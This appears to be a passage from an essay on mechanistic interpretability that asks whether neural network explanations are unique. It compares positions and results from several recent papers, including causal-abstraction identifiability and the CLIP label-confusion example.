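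More interventions help. If we switch off either neuron alone in the full network, the output stays the same, but if we switch off both, it stops following the input. The correct explanation is that the network has two pathways, and either is enough to make the output follow the input. Neither of the simplest circuits shows this.

### Whether to look for one true explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that explanations help them predict and control the network. This is a little like van Fraassen's advice to accept a theory without believing all of it. If uniqueness matters, they recommend stricter causal criteria, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and require a reason for leaving out any component. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since one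 extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. They also suggest testing each explanation in several ways.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more openly realist. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a network that handles new cases well contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour. They count a researcher's account as faithful if it matches the network's intermediate steps at each layer as well as its outputs. They support this view by applying the no-miracles argument to accounts that successfully predict the network's internal values.

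Their standard is good, and it would rule out many circuits that match only the outputs. The argument for uniqueness is weaker. A network's success is evidence that it has learned some real structure, but there may be several good ways to summarise that structure. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, a complete record of the network's calculations is always available, but it is usually too long to help anyone understand the network.

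Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for "One True Decomposition". Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their question. Williams and colleagues also think that studying mechanisms is no replacement for studying behaviour. Unusual mistakes and edge cases can reveal which algorithm a system uses, and researchers need to know what a system does before they can explain how.

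Learning about a mechanism can also help researchers predict behaviour they haven't seen. Kästner and Crook give an example in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would identify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary tests hadn't revealed this weakness. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and suggested that other labels would cause similar ones. People who care only about prediction therefore have a reason to prefer some explanations over others, even when all of them fit the behaviour so far.

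### Assumptions that make an explanation unique

Some recent results show when an explanation would be unique. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, assume that a network's many neurons affect each other only through a smaller number of factors. We still need a way to choose between different sets of factors. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* each affect neurons *c* and *d*. This could be because:

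- *a* and *b* both feed one factor, which affects *c* and *d*.
- *a* and *b* feed separate factors, each of which affects both *c* and *d*.
- *a* and *b* both feed two factors, one of which affects *c* and the other *d*.

Saulus and colleagues also assume that every factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one that only that factor affects. Only the first account meets this assumption, because in the second both factors affect *c* and *d*, and in the third *a* and *b* each feed both factors. From this and some further assumptions, they prove that the high-level causal model is unique, apart from simple changes in how we represent the factors.

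They tested their method on simulated systems whose factors they knew, and applied it to a network that does arithmetic. These results don't show how often the method's assumptions hold in large language models. Another proposal, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), requires a set of features to be complete, meaning that we can calculate what each feature becomes after the next layer using only features in the set. This condition is demanding, but researchers can at least check it against the network's internal values.

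Many interpretability studies rely on unstated assumptions. McCormick points out that when researchers swap values to locate a mechanism, they usually assume that they have found all the relevant pathways and that the swap hasn't activated a normally dormant one. Méloux and colleagues' circuits and Yavuz's disjoint sets of neurons show why the first assumption is risky.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that it may be easier to find out whether different methods lead to equivalent features than whether any of them has found the true ones. But circuit searches are less independent of one another than the methods for counting molecules were. Most judge a connection by how the output changes without it, so a shared mistake could make them agree. They don't yet agree even on whether the early or late layers matter most in GPT-2's name task.
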